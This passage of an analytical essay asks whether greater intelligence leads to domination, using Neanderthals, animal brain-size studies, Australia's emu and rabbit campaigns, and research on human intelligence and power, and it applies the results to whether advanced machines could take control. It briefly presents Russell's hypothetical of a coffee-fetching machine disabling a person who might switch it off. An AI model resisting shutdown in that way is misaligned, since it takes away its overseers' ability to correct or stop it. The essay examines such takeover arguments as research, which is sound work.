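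The two accounts mostly answer different questions. Henrich assumes that mental abilities are much the same in all human populations, and explains why some have more technology than others. Pinker explains why humans could develop technology when other species could not. Individual intelligence, including the ability to learn from others, let people build a culture that no other animal could use. That culture then took a very long time to give them much control.

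### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia until about 40,000 years ago. Their brains averaged roughly 1,400 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, at least as large as those of people today. They hunted big animals, controlled fire and made glue from birch bark. If brain size decided which species dominates, Neanderthals should have competed successfully with modern humans.

Modern humans lived at the caves of Skhul and Qafzeh, in what is now Israel, around 100,000 years ago, but by about 60,000 years ago the people living in the region were Neanderthals. Modern humans spread through Europe only later, and they overlapped with Neanderthals there for several thousand years before the Neanderthals disappeared.

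Neanderthals may have disappeared because they thought less well than modern humans, despite their large brains. In 2018 Takanori Kochiyama and colleagues estimated that Neanderthals had a relatively small cerebellum, which helps with movement and probably with language and planning (*Reconstructing the Neanderthal brain using computational anatomy*). Their sample was very small, with skulls from four Neanderthals and four early modern humans. In 2022 Anneline Pinson and colleagues reported that the modern human version of the gene TKTL1 produces more neurons in the developing frontal lobe than the Neanderthal version (*Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex of modern humans than Neanderthals*). Their experiments used mice, ferrets and laboratory-grown tissue. Critics pointed out that some people alive today carry the older version with no known ill effects.

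Differences in culture might explain why one species replaced another that was equally clever. In *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (2016), William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki modelled two species in which population size and level of culture affect each other. In the model, a small group of newcomers could replace a larger resident population if the newcomers' culture was sufficiently advanced. Modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals this way, but archaeologists still disagree about how far ahead modern humans were when they arrived.

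Recent genetic studies point to a small Neanderthal population. In *Genetic insights into the social organization of Neanderthals*, Laurits Skov and colleagues (2022) analysed DNA from 13 Neanderthals in two Siberian caves and found signs of inbreeding that suggested communities of only 10 to 20 people. In *Long genetic and social isolation in Neanderthals before their extinction*, Ludovic Slimak and colleagues (2024) described a late Neanderthal from southern France, nicknamed Thorin, whose lineage had apparently exchanged no genes with other Neanderthals for about 50,000 years, although some lived fairly close by. Liming Li and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent gene flow between Neanderthals and modern humans over the past 200,000 years*, found that the two groups had interbred repeatedly during that time. After allowing for DNA that Neanderthals had inherited from modern humans, the team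 lowered the estimate of the Neanderthal population by about 20%.

Small populations can die out through bad luck. Krist Vaesen, a critic of Henrich, and colleagues simulated this for Neanderthals in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* (2019). Inbreeding alone wiped out only the smallest populations, but the risk of extinction became considerable once they added random variation in births and deaths and the difficulty of finding mates when there are few people. The simulated Neanderthals were just as capable as modern humans and faced no competition from them.

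Some groups of modern humans died out too. Arev Sümer and colleagues (2024), in *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, analysed the genomes of people who lived about 45,000 years ago at Ranis in Germany and Zlatý kůň in Czechia. They belonged to one small population with no known descendants today. Later groups survived, perhaps because more people kept arriving from elsewhere. The Neanderthals did not vanish completely, since most people outside Africa get 1% to 2% of their DNA from them.

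The Neanderthals' small numbers made them vulnerable, but they had survived in small numbers for hundreds of thousands of years. They disappeared within a few thousand years of modern humans' arrival, which suggests that competition contributed. The case is a poor test of whether intelligence brings domination, because nobody knows which species was more intelligent. But it does show that one human species could replace another without larger brains or any proven lead in intelligence.

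### What a machine would inherit

The cultural account weakens the analogy between chimpanzees facing humans and humans facing machines. If cleverer brains alone gave humans almost no control for most of their history, a cleverer machine would not automatically gain much control either. Grace writes that human-level intelligence without culture gets you "nearly nothing".

But a machine can start with human culture. Kanzi could use very little of what people knew, whereas a language model begins with a large share of what they have written down. It does not need to spend 300,000 years discovering farming and metalwork. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at extracting information from humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating with each other. If she is right, the cultural account explains why intelligence did so little for early humans, but it gives little reassurance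 about machines.

Machines can also copy skills more easily than humans can. In Henrich's model, a small population loses difficult skills because learners copy them badly. A computer program can be copied exactly, which makes both α and β zero in the model. Skills then never decay, however few copies exist, but they also don't improve through lucky copying mistakes, so any progress has to come from deliberate research.

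Some knowledge is hard to get from reading. People also learn by copying habits, working beside experts and using things that others have made. As Grace points out, whoever owns a factory benefits from the thought that went into its design, even if nobody wrote it down. A machine that relied on a written nardoo recipe with a washing step missing would endanger its customers, just as leaving out that step endangered Burke and Wills. Machines could learn much of this in the same ways as people if they had the same opportunities, so their disadvantage may be temporary.

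Even a machine that knew everything people know would not necessarily have better technology than they do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years. Grace observes that the mathematician John von Neumann worked on it and his intelligence did not make the work quick. She argues that a machine twice as clever as any person would get a larger share of the technology that society already has, rather than technology twice as good. It would need to work on the scale of a whole society to outdo that society's research.

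In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Magnus Vinding similarly describes human ingenuity as one component in a huge system of tools that people use to make new tools. Elsewhere he imagines everyone waking up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Their cars would go no faster, and their power stations would produce no more energy. They might design better ones, but they would still have to build them.

Pinker's account is more worrying because it gives a reason why faster thinkers beat slower ones. Humans overwhelmed other animals by inventing new methods of attack faster than the animals could evolve defences. A machine that planned in seconds what takes people weeks might have a similar advantage over them. But people would be much harder to overwhelm than mammoths were, because unlike mammoths they can notice a new kind of trap, work out how it operates and warn other groups, all within days. They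 also have access to the same recorded knowledge as the machine.

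## Do more intelligent species generally prevail?

Elephants are far cleverer than gnats, but Grace points out that they do not rule gnats and have no obviously greater control over the environment. The example is weaker than it looks, because an elephant would gain almost nothing from ruling gnats. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives a better one. Chimpanzees would be safer without the leopards in their forests, but leopards still kill them. Chimpanzees occasionally attack leopards too, and researchers in Tanzania's Mahale Mountains watched a group take a leopard cub from its den and kill it. But this gave the chimpanzees no control over leopards.

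Whether more intelligent species prevail depends on what "prevail" means. It could mean being numerous, escaping extinction, settling in new places or controlling what happens to other species. Only the last is domination, and a species can do well on the others without it. Most studies of survival and settlement use brain size relative to body size as a rough stand-in for intelligence.

### Numbers

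Bar-On and colleagues' census of life on Earth compares living things by the weight of carbon in their bodies, so a whale counts for more than a worm.

| Group | Billions of tonnes of carbon |
|---|---|
| Bacteria | 70 |
| Fish | 0.7 |
| Insects, spiders and other land arthropods | 0.2 |
| Livestock | 0.1 |
| Humans | 0.06 |
| Termites | 0.05 |
| One species of Antarctic krill | 0.05 |
| Wild mammals | 0.007 |

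A species doesn't need intelligence to be abundant. The world's termites together weigh about as much as humanity, and so does a single species of krill. Bacteria weigh about a thousand times as much, although the figure could be ten times higher or lower.

A species can even be abundant because another dominates it. Livestock outweigh people because people breed them to eat, and a farmer decides how long each animal lives. People's effect on the numbers of other species is better evidence of their power. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the total weight of wild land mammals has fallen about sevenfold since before the great extinctions of large animals, and that of marine mammals about fivefold. Yet the total weight of all mammals has risen about fourfold because of people and their livestock. The researchers call their estimates of past vertebrate numbers a crude first step, but it would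 be remarkable for one species to cause even much smaller changes.

### Settling in new places

People have released animals all over the world, sometimes by accident, creating a natural experiment. If intelligence helps an animal cope with unfamiliar food and predators, more intelligent species should establish themselves more often. Sol, Duncan and colleagues (2005) tested this on more than 600 bird introductions in *Big brains, enhanced cognition and response of birds to novel environment*. Species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. So were species that often did something new, such as trying an unfamiliar food, which makes it more likely that cognition explains the result.

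*Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments* (Sol, Bacher and colleagues, 2008) covers about 440 introductions of 66 mammal species, 343 of which led to a lasting population. Species with large brains for their body size succeeded more often, even after allowing for how many animals were released and how many kinds of habitat the species could use. But the size of the effect is uncertain. In the simplest model the estimate was 1.45 with a standard error of 0.64, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.7. Absolute brain size made no detectable difference.

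Results for other animals are mixed. *Smart Moves*, a 2011 study of amphibians and reptiles, found that larger-brained species settled more successfully in six of seven regions of the world. Smaller-brained species did better in Australasia, perhaps because food is scarce there and brains use a lot of energy. Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* describes an analysis of 133 introductions of 17 fish species that found no effect of brain size. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success*, a 2023 study of parrots in the United States, also found no effect, though it describes its model as cursory. In that study, only the time since a species first arrived mattered.

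A species can settle somewhere without spreading further, so Capellini, Baker and colleagues (2015), in *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success*, studied settling and spreading separately in 172 species of introduced mammals. Species that produced more young did better at both, as did those that people had released in more places. The researchers did not test brain size, and Sol's group had found no advantage for fast-breeding mammals. But if fast breeding does help, larger brains have a disadvantage, because large-brained mammals tend to breed slowly.

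### Survival

Two studies of extinction in mammals seem to contradict each other. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago. Brains do not fossilise, so the study measured the space inside the skull. The survivors' brains were 83% larger on average than those of extinct species of similar body size. The difference fell to 53% after allowing for the broad group each species belonged to, such as primates or carnivores, and to 14% after allowing for the whole family tree.

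The drop from 83% to 14% matters because close relatives are not independent evidence. Ground sloths and the giant relatives of armadillos had small brains, and almost all the large species died out. But they lived in the Americas, which along with Australia lost the most species, so they may have died out because of where they lived. Body size also predicted survival much better than brain size did. A model with body size and family relationships accounted for 81% of the variation in which species survived, and adding brain size raised this only to 84%.

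By contrast, Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, found that large brains are now a disadvantage. They compared the brain sizes of 474 living mammal species with each species' status on the Red List, the international register of threatened species. They then used path analysis, which separates direct effects from indirect ones by comparing different models of what influences what.

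Across all the species, brain size had no direct effect on the risk of extinction. But larger-brained mammals have longer pregnancies and wean their young later, and both are associated with a higher risk. A species that breeds slowly can't quickly replace the animals that hunters kill. In primates, larger brains were also directly linked to higher risk. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues cite an experiment on guppies as evidence that larger brains reduce breeding. Guppies bred for large brains produced 19% fewer offspring than those bred for small ones.

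The two studies can both be right. Gonzalez-Voyer's group looked only at living species, so their data leave out the small-brained animals that had already died out. The threats have changed too. An animal that could learn new behaviour might have found fresh pasture when the climate changed, or learned to avoid people with spears. Learning helps much less against guns or the loss of a whole forest, so the disadvantage of breeding slowly may now outweigh the benefit of a larger brain. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tests it, and slow breeding should have been a handicap against Stone Age hunters as well.

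Eric Abelson's research also suggests that the effect of brain size has reversed. UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* describes his study of 224 carnivore species that lived between 40 million and 12,000 years ago. Those with relatively large brains were much less likely to die out in any given period, except among the largest tenth of species, where brain size made little difference. He found the opposite among living mammals, with small, large-brained animals doing worst, according to Stanford. Abelson blames people for the change.

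If he is right, defenders of premise 2 can claim some support from the reversal. Intelligence seems to have helped animals survive until one species became powerful enough to threaten all the others, after which moderate intelligence gave little protection. But survival is much less than control, which the large-brained carnivores of the past never had.

### Control over other species

Controlling another species can take very little intelligence. Leafcutter ants grow fungus for food, and other ants guard aphids and drink the sugary liquid the aphids produce. Some ants raid the nests of other species and carry off the young, which grow up to work for the raiders. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* has no brain, but the ants it infects climb a plant and lock their jaws onto it, and the fungus then sheds its spores from their bodies. Such control is lasting, but each species controls only a few others,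 by a method that evolved over a very long time.

Chimpanzees can do other species great harm without controlling them. At Ngogo in Uganda, the number of red colobus monkeys fell by nearly 90% between the 1970s and the 2000s, and researchers mainly blame hunting by chimpanzees. The chimpanzees were using up their own food supply rather than managing it as a farmer would, by keeping enough monkeys to breed.

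Human ancestors may have harmed their competitors long before they controlled them. Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues (2020), in *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa*, examined four million years of fossils and found that large carnivores died out faster as the brains of human ancestors grew. Extinctions also correlated with changes in vegetation, and two long trends can easily coincide without one causing the other. This evidence again covers only the human line, not intelligent species in general.

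### The emus and the rabbits

Critics of premise 2 often point out that Australia once lost a war against emus. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski used the story in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. In his telling, the army chased the birds in trucks with machine guns, and the emus won by scattering like guerrillas.

In 1932, up to 20,000 emus were eating and trampling wheat around Campion in Western Australia. The farmers, many of them First World War veterans, asked the defence minister, Sir George Pearce, for machine guns. He sent Major G. P. W. Meredith of the Royal Australian Artillery with two soldiers, two Lewis guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition.

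On 4 November the soldiers lay in wait near a dam for about a thousand emus, but the gun jammed after they had killed about a dozen. They then mounted a gun on a truck, but the truck couldn't catch the emus and shook too much for the gunner to fire. Pearce withdrew the soldiers on 8 November but sent them back within a week. By the time Pearce recalled them in December, Meredith claimed 986 kills from 9,860 rounds, which is suspicious because it is exactly ten rounds per bird. Even if his count was right, the soldiers had killed only about one emu in twenty.

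The emus defeated Meredith's expedition, so a large lead in intelligence and weapons doesn't guarantee success in a particular undertaking. But the expedition was only three men with two guns, and people kept control of the continent. The government then offered bounties, and hunters claimed more than 57,000 in six months of 1934. Farmers also put up better fences. On King Island and Kangaroo Island, emus had already died out in the nineteenth century after people hunted them and burned their habitat. The mainland birds survived partly because nobody was willing to pay to exterminate them.

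Rabbits are a better example for the critics, because Australians have tried much harder to get rid of them. A landowner released about two dozen in Victoria in 1859, and there were hundreds of millions by the middle of the twentieth century. Western Australia built a fence more than 1,800 kilometres long, but rabbits got past it. In 1950 scientists released myxomatosis, a viral disease that killed most of the rabbits it reached. The survivors bred, resistance spread, and Australia still has roughly 200 million rabbits. Fast breeding has let them survive more than a century of attempts to remove them, though they don't threaten human control of Australia.

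### The drive to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our own violent primate ancestors. Intelligence, they write, helps achieve goals but doesn't set them. Female Asian elephants are very clever and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and female orangutans don't seek dominance either. Male Asian elephants do fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate. Zador and LeCun conclude that the drive has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and that machines won't have it because they did not evolve by natural selection.

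This argument concerns motive, so it does not affect premise 2. A peaceful elephant might lack the ability to dominate, or have it and never use it. The examples also concern how animals treat their own species, whereas people control pigs for food, without any urge to outrank them.

Russell made a similar point about machines when he debated the article with its authors on Facebook. He imagined a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee and a person who might switch it off. If the machine can disable that person without losing anything, the best plan for getting the coffee includes doing so, even though nobody gave the machine a survival instinct or a drive to dominate. His example assumes that the machine plans perfectly and has no other goal, and Grace disputes the assumption about goals.

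Animals may also leave their rivals alone because fighting costs too much. A commenter on the LessWrong post cites the Hawk–Dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. Two animals want something worth V. A "hawk" fights for it and a "dove" gives way to a hawk, while two doves split the value. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser suffers an injury that costs C. If C is greater than V, the population settles at

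share of hawks = V / C

If winning the prize adds 2 points and an injury subtracts 10, only a fifth of the animals are hawks. If there were more hawks, they would injure each other so often that doves would do better. If an injury subtracts less than the prize adds, every animal becomes a hawk.

The commenter adds that cleverness can even be a disadvantage in such contests. If two drivers speed towards each other and one has visibly thrown away the steering wheel, a rational opponent has to swerve. This may explain how a stupid party sometimes beats a clever one, but only if the clever one has a lot to lose from a crash. People who drain a marsh risk almost nothing from the frogs. A large enough lead in ability could therefore let one party dominate another with little risk to itself.

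### A single case

Humans are the only species with wide control over others, so the strongest evidence that intelligence leads to domination is a single case, or "a sample size of 1", as *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* puts it. Humans have unusual intelligence, but also language, skilful hands, large-scale cooperation and accumulated culture. One case can't show which of these traits were necessary, or whether intelligence would have been enough with fewer of the others.

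Defenders of premise 2 can reply that intelligence brings little power below some threshold and a great deal above it. One commenter puts the threshold at the ability to make weapons better than other animals' natural ones. This would explain why larger brains give most animals only a modest advantage while people control nearly all other animals. If so, elephants and chimpanzees are poor counterexamples, because neither has reached the threshold. It may also be unreasonable to ask for a second example of a species that dominates through intelligence, since the first to reach the threshold might prevent any other from reaching it.

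With only one species above the supposed threshold, almost any uniquely human trait could define it. The post's author thinks there might be a similar divide between people and future machines, but knows of no good reason to be, say, 90% confident of one. Without a second divide, people and machines would both have weapons, plans and accumulated knowledge. Chimpanzees have never had these advantages when facing people. Neanderthals came closest, but nobody knows whether they were less intelligent than modern humans.

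## Do more intelligent people gain more power?

Humans are only one example of a dominant species, but researchers have compared the intelligence and careers of millions of people. They can't measure power directly, so they look at income, wealth and positions of authority. All of these help people get what they want, but none amounts to domination. A chief executive can dismiss employees but can't stop them from working elsewhere, and a mayor can lose the next election. The studies can show whether intelligence helps people get ahead, which is less than premise 2 requires.

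### Income and wealth

*Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2007) combined the results of longitudinal studies, which test people when they are young and follow them into adulthood, so later success can't be the cause of a high score. Intelligence correlated at 0.56 with education (59 studies, about 85,000 people), 0.43 with occupational status (45 studies, about 72,000 people), and only 0.20 with income (31 studies, about 59,000 people).

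Education unsurprisingly has the strongest link to intelligence, since schools and universities select people with tests that resemble intelligence tests. Income depends on many other things, including family background. A combined measure of parents' social position predicted income almost as well as intelligence did, with a correlation of 0.18. Strenze concludes that intelligence is a powerful predictor of success, but not overwhelmingly better than parental status or school grades.

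Wealth may be a better measure of power than income, because a fortune can buy a company or pay for an election campaign. Jay Zagorsky examined both in *Do you have to be smart to be rich?* (2007), using a survey that had followed 7,403 Americans since 1979. Their intelligence test scores correlated 0.30 with their income in their forties and 0.16 with their net worth at that age. After Zagorsky allowed for schooling and other differences, higher scores still went with higher income but no longer with greater wealth. Adjusting for schooling may hide part of the benefit of intelligence, since intelligence helps people do well at school.

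Zagorsky estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone with an IQ of 100. The extra money is useful, but it wouldn't make anyone powerful. Grace cites this range as evidence that intelligence doesn't overwhelm other advantages.

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) examines whether an average difference hides a stronger effect among the very highest earners, using data on 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a compulsory test for military service. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, though they earned twice as much as those in the next 2%, according to Linköping University (2023). The researchers suspect that luck and family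 background matter a great deal at this level. The study covered only men in Sweden and measured only cognitive skills (University of Amsterdam, 2023).

A modest correlation between ability and earnings would produce only a modest average ability among the top earners. If both followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.3, the top 1% of earners would average only 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in ability. But they should still average higher than the men just below them, so the surprising part of the Swedish result is that average ability stops rising with earnings at the top.

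The relation between ability and earnings may not flatten at the top elsewhere. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) compared Finnish conscripts' cognitive test scores with their earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings had an average score at about the 60th percentile. The average was at about the 68th percentile for men at the 90th percentile of earnings and at the 80th for the top 1% of earners, so it rose faster near the top. The Finnish records also did not show the highest-paid men's exact earnings, which would tend to make the relation look flatter than it was.

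Terviö's note is a very preliminary draft, and he calls the difference between the two countries a mystery. One possible cause is that the highest earners can often choose whether to take income as wages or business profit, which the two countries may count differently. The curves look very similar for the bottom 90% of earners.

Even if the Swedish plateau is real, it doesn't show that extra intelligence stops being useful at some level. The average ability of top earners also depends on how many people get there by other routes, such as taking over a parent's firm. To find out what extra ability is worth, we need to compare how much people at each level of ability go on to earn. Terviö did this too, and found that average earnings rose with ability at every level, a little more steeply at the top.

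### Leaders, executives and politicians

In *Intelligence and Leadership* (2004), Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies combined 151 samples, with about 40,000 people in total, from settings such as businesses, the military and groups of students. The correlation between intelligence and leadership was 0.17 in the raw data, 0.21 after they corrected for measurement error, and 0.27 after they also corrected for the narrow range of ability in many samples. They concluded that the link was considerably weaker than researchers had thought.

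Leadership correlated much more strongly with how intelligent people seemed to others than with their test scores. Seeming clever may help someone become a leader, or people may assume that whoever is in charge must be clever. *Intelligence and Success* (Strenze, 2015) lists separate correlations from the same review. Intelligence correlated at 0.25 with becoming a group's leader and 0.33 with how productive the group was, but only 0.17 with how highly the members rated the leader. So intelligence may improve a leader's work more than the leader's standing with the group.

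Being much more intelligent than one's followers might even count against a leader. John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Simonton (2017) asked the colleagues of 379 middle managers to rate their leadership. The ratings rose with the managers' intelligence up to an IQ of about 120, then fell. Simonton had predicted such a peak because he thought people find it hard to follow someone whose reasoning is too far above their own. However, few of the managers were far above the peak, and the study measured colleagues' opinions of the managers, not the managers' power.

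The heads of large companies have more power than most of the leaders in Judge's review. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) matched the military records of 1.3 million Swedish men with their later careers. All the men had taken a cognitive test at 18, and a psychologist had interviewed each of them to judge qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. About 26,000 of them ran a company between 2004 and 2010.

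The median chief executive of a large company (one with assets above about $1.3 billion) had scored higher than 83% of men on the cognitive test. He had done better than 92% of them in the interview and was taller than 74%. Fewer than one in five of these executives were in the top 5% for cognitive ability. Adams and colleagues estimated how much each trait contributed to a man's chance of running a company, and gave the interview 58% of the weight, the cognitive test 31% and height 12%. By their calculation, an extra centimetre of height raised that chance nearly as much as an extra IQ point.

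More than 60,000 men had a better combination of these traits than the median chief executive of a large company. Many may not have wanted the job, and some became doctors or academics. But about 18,000 worked in management, including 3,610 who ran smaller companies. For every chief executive of a large company, more than a hundred of these men were in lower management jobs. Adams and colleagues conclude that such traits may be necessary for reaching the top but are not sufficient, and mention experience, connections and luck as other possible causes.

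Inheritance matters as well. Men who ran their own family's companies scored about half a standard deviation lower on the cognitive test than the heads of other companies. They may have had other advantages, such as learning about the business early, but fewer of them would probably have got the job in open competition.

Political office gives people authority over many more lives. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues used the same kind of military records to study Swedish politicians in *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017). Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man on the cognitive test, and members of parliament 0.84, or about 10 and 13 IQ points. Scores rose at each step, from unsuccessful candidates for local councils to councillors, mayors and members of parliament.

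Family background explains only part of this. Sweden's councillors come from families with almost the same spread of incomes as the whole population. They also scored higher than their own brothers, by a margin 70% as large as their lead over the average man. Brothers grow up in the same household, so rich or well-connected parents are unlikely to explain that margin.

However, the professions with the most intelligent people are not the most powerful ones. The table gives average intelligence and leadership scores in 2011 for men born between 1951 and 1980. Both scores run from 1 to 9, and the average man scores about 5 on each. The leadership score comes from the psychologist's interview.

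| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Local councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives (250 or more employees) | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

The political scientists outscored the members of parliament on the cognitive test but did much worse in the interview. The interview may partly measure intelligence in a wider sense, since judging what other people want is a cognitive problem. The psychologists also saw each man's test results beforehand, so the two scores aren't fully independent. Still, qualities other than intelligence, such as persistence and emotional stability, seem to matter at least as much for getting into office.

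Dal Bó and colleagues warn against applying results from one country to the rest of the world. Sweden is a stable democracy where parties choose the candidates and pay nearly all campaign costs. Intelligence might matter less where office depends on money or family, or more where a politician has to outwit violent rivals.

### Exceptional ability

Most of these studies contain few people of exceptional ability, and the tests can't tell those few apart. The highest score on the Swedish test covers the top 4% of men, so someone who just reached it gets the same score as a genius. The psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971 to follow people of exceptional ability. The study found them by giving 12- and 13-year-olds a university entrance test meant for students about four years older.

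*Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (2014), by David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell, describes the lives of 1,650 people in their early fifties who had been in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning. Together they had published 85 books and 7,572 academic articles and obtained 681 patents. About 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.4% were lawyers at major firms or organisations, and 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies.

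The 2.3% figure must be many times the rate among Americans in general, since very few people ever run a large company. But nearly 98% of the group had not become top executives, and many had ordinary professional careers. The study also can't show how much of their success came from ability alone. Children usually entered the talent search because a school or parent encouraged them, and many then got advanced teaching that equally clever children elsewhere did not.

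Jonathan Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005) compared members of the study by their scores at 13 and found that, even within the top 1%, those with the highest scores later had more doctorates, patents and posts at leading universities, and higher incomes. This is evidence against the common idea that intelligence stops mattering above an IQ of about 120. Terviö cites research using Finnish data in which about 7% of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test had become inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

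Exceptional ability seems to help more in invention and research than in pursuing authority. Grace suspects that even some of the clearest successes of clever people come from displaying intelligence rather than using it to make decisions. Writers and comedians can become rich and famous by impressing an audience, while scientists and engineers, who use their intelligence to decide what to do, less often become either. If intelligence were very useful for strategy, she would expect using it that way to bring at least as much wealth and fame as displaying it. She admits that the difference may only reflect which professions give huge rewards to a few people at the top.

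### What a correlation of 0.3 means

The correlations with income and leadership lie mostly between 0.2 and 0.3. Suppose that the correlation between intelligence and power is 0.3 and that both follow a bell curve. Consider someone whose intelligence is four standard deviations above the mean, a level that about one person in 30,000 reaches. Our best guess for that person's power is

0.3 × 4 = 1.2 standard deviations above the mean

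This best guess is higher than the power of about 88% of people, but people of equal intelligence vary widely around it. The standard deviation of their power is √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95, almost as large as in the whole population. To be at least three standard deviations above the mean in power, the person would have to be at least 1.8 above the best guess, or about 1.9 of these smaller standard deviations (1.8 ÷ 0.95). The chance of this is about 3%.

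About 0.135% of the population, or one person in 740, has that much power. An exceptionally intelligent person is therefore about 22 times as likely to have it as someone picked at random. But 97% of people with such exceptional intelligence do not have that much power.

The result also explains why few powerful people are geniuses. In a population of a million, about 1,350 people would be more than three standard deviations above the mean in power. Only about 30 would be four or more standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, and roughly one of those 30 would also be among the 1,350. The powerful would be about one standard deviation more intelligent than average, but nearly all of them would be much less intelligent than the top 30. Looking only at a brilliant billionaire is therefore misleading. A sceptic in the online discussion *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence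 results in vastly increased power?* calls this survivorship bias, because observers forget the many equally clever people who never became powerful.

Intelligence thus helps people gain power but does not determine who gets it. Even the 3% who succeed would not dominate anyone in the sense relevant to premise 2. One person in 740 might be a senior official or own a large business, but a country has thousands of such people, and they limit one another's power.

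### Are people too alike?

Defenders of premise 2 reply, with good reason, that people are so similar in intelligence that other advantages decide who comes out on top, so competition among people is weak evidence of what a far larger lead would do. One participant in the same discussion argues that all humans have about the same intelligence compared with a Gila monster, a kind of lizard, so it should be no surprise that money and connections matter so much among them. The participant then imagines an adult with Einstein's intelligence learning chess by playing five-year-olds. The children might win the first few games but would soon stop winning.

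This reply relies on range restriction, which means that a correlation weakens when a sample covers only a narrow range of one variable. Among chief executives, for example, the traits that Adams and colleagues measured explained only about 9% of the variation in pay, but men with very low scores had rarely become chief executives. The same traits could explain more of the variation in pay among a wider range of men.

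We can calculate how much stronger a correlation would become in a group with a wider range of intelligence, if two assumptions hold. The relation has to be linear, so that each extra unit of intelligence adds the same amount of power. The scatter also has to be constant, so that luck and other causes make power vary just as much at every level of intelligence. If r is the correlation in the original group and intelligence has u times as large a standard deviation in the wider one, then

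correlation in the wider group = r × u / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

With r = 0.3 and u = 5, the numerator is 1.5 and the denominator is √3.16, or about 1.78, so the correlation is about 0.84.

Widening the range of intelligence increases its contribution to the variation in power without changing the contribution of anything else or the usefulness of an extra IQ point. In the original group, intelligence accounts for 0.09 units of the variation and everything else for 0.91. Spreading intelligence five times as widely multiplies its contribution by 25, to 2.25, and leaves the other 0.91 unchanged. Intelligence then accounts for 2.25 out of 3.16 units, or 71% of the variation instead of 9%.

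The table applies the same assumptions to a single mind beyond the human range by extending the line from the example to higher levels of intelligence. All values are in standard deviations of the human population.

| Intelligence above the human mean | Best guess for power | Chance that power is above 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 3% |
| 6 | 1.8 | 10% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 50% |
| 15 | 4.5 | 94% |
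| 20 | 6.0 | 99.9% |

So even if intelligence and power are only weakly related among people, a mind that is far enough ahead could be almost certain to gain more power, but its lead would have to be enormous. If power followed a bell curve exactly, the most powerful of eight billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the line reaches that level only when intelligence is 21 standard deviations above the mean. Nobody knows what it would mean for a machine to be that far above people, because IQ only ranks humans against each other.

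Grace rejects the claim that people are too alike in intelligence for the differences to show up in who has power, and points to the wide range of human performance at chess. If intelligence were a decisive advantage, differences this large should already have some visible effect.

The formula gives a rough idea of how much Grace's answer matters. People's chess ratings span about 2,000 points, and including the best engines widens the range to about 2,850, or 1.4 times as much. If the standard deviation of intelligence grew by the same factor, a correlation of 0.3 would rise only to about 0.4. The figure of 0.84 assumed a fivefold increase. But machines are ahead by far more at some other tasks, such as arithmetic, where they are billions of times faster than people. Grace's answer is strongest for abilities where the best people are already close to the best possible performance. It does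 not rule out a much larger lead in the abilities that bring power.

Her comparison also concerns performance, which depends partly on training, so people can differ widely in a trained skill but less in general intelligence. However, if defenders of premise 2 say that only a vast difference in underlying intelligence counts, they can no longer cite machines that merely outperform people at particular tasks as evidence.

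The assumption that power rises in a straight line with intelligence is harder to defend than either side's view of the human range. Children grow about six centimetres a year between the ages of five and ten, and a line through those years would make a fifty-year-old nearly four metres tall. The relation could flatten in a similar way. The sceptic in the online discussion suggests that many important decisions depend on information nobody has, so a vastly more intelligent mind might choose a plan with a 48% chance of success instead of 45%. The relation could also steepen if some level of intelligence made it possible to invent weapons or schemes that nobody else could understand.

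Power might also vary differently among equally intelligent machines than among equally intelligent people. People of equal intelligence differ in power partly because they have different families, friends and legal rights. A machine could lack all of these or have its own advantages.

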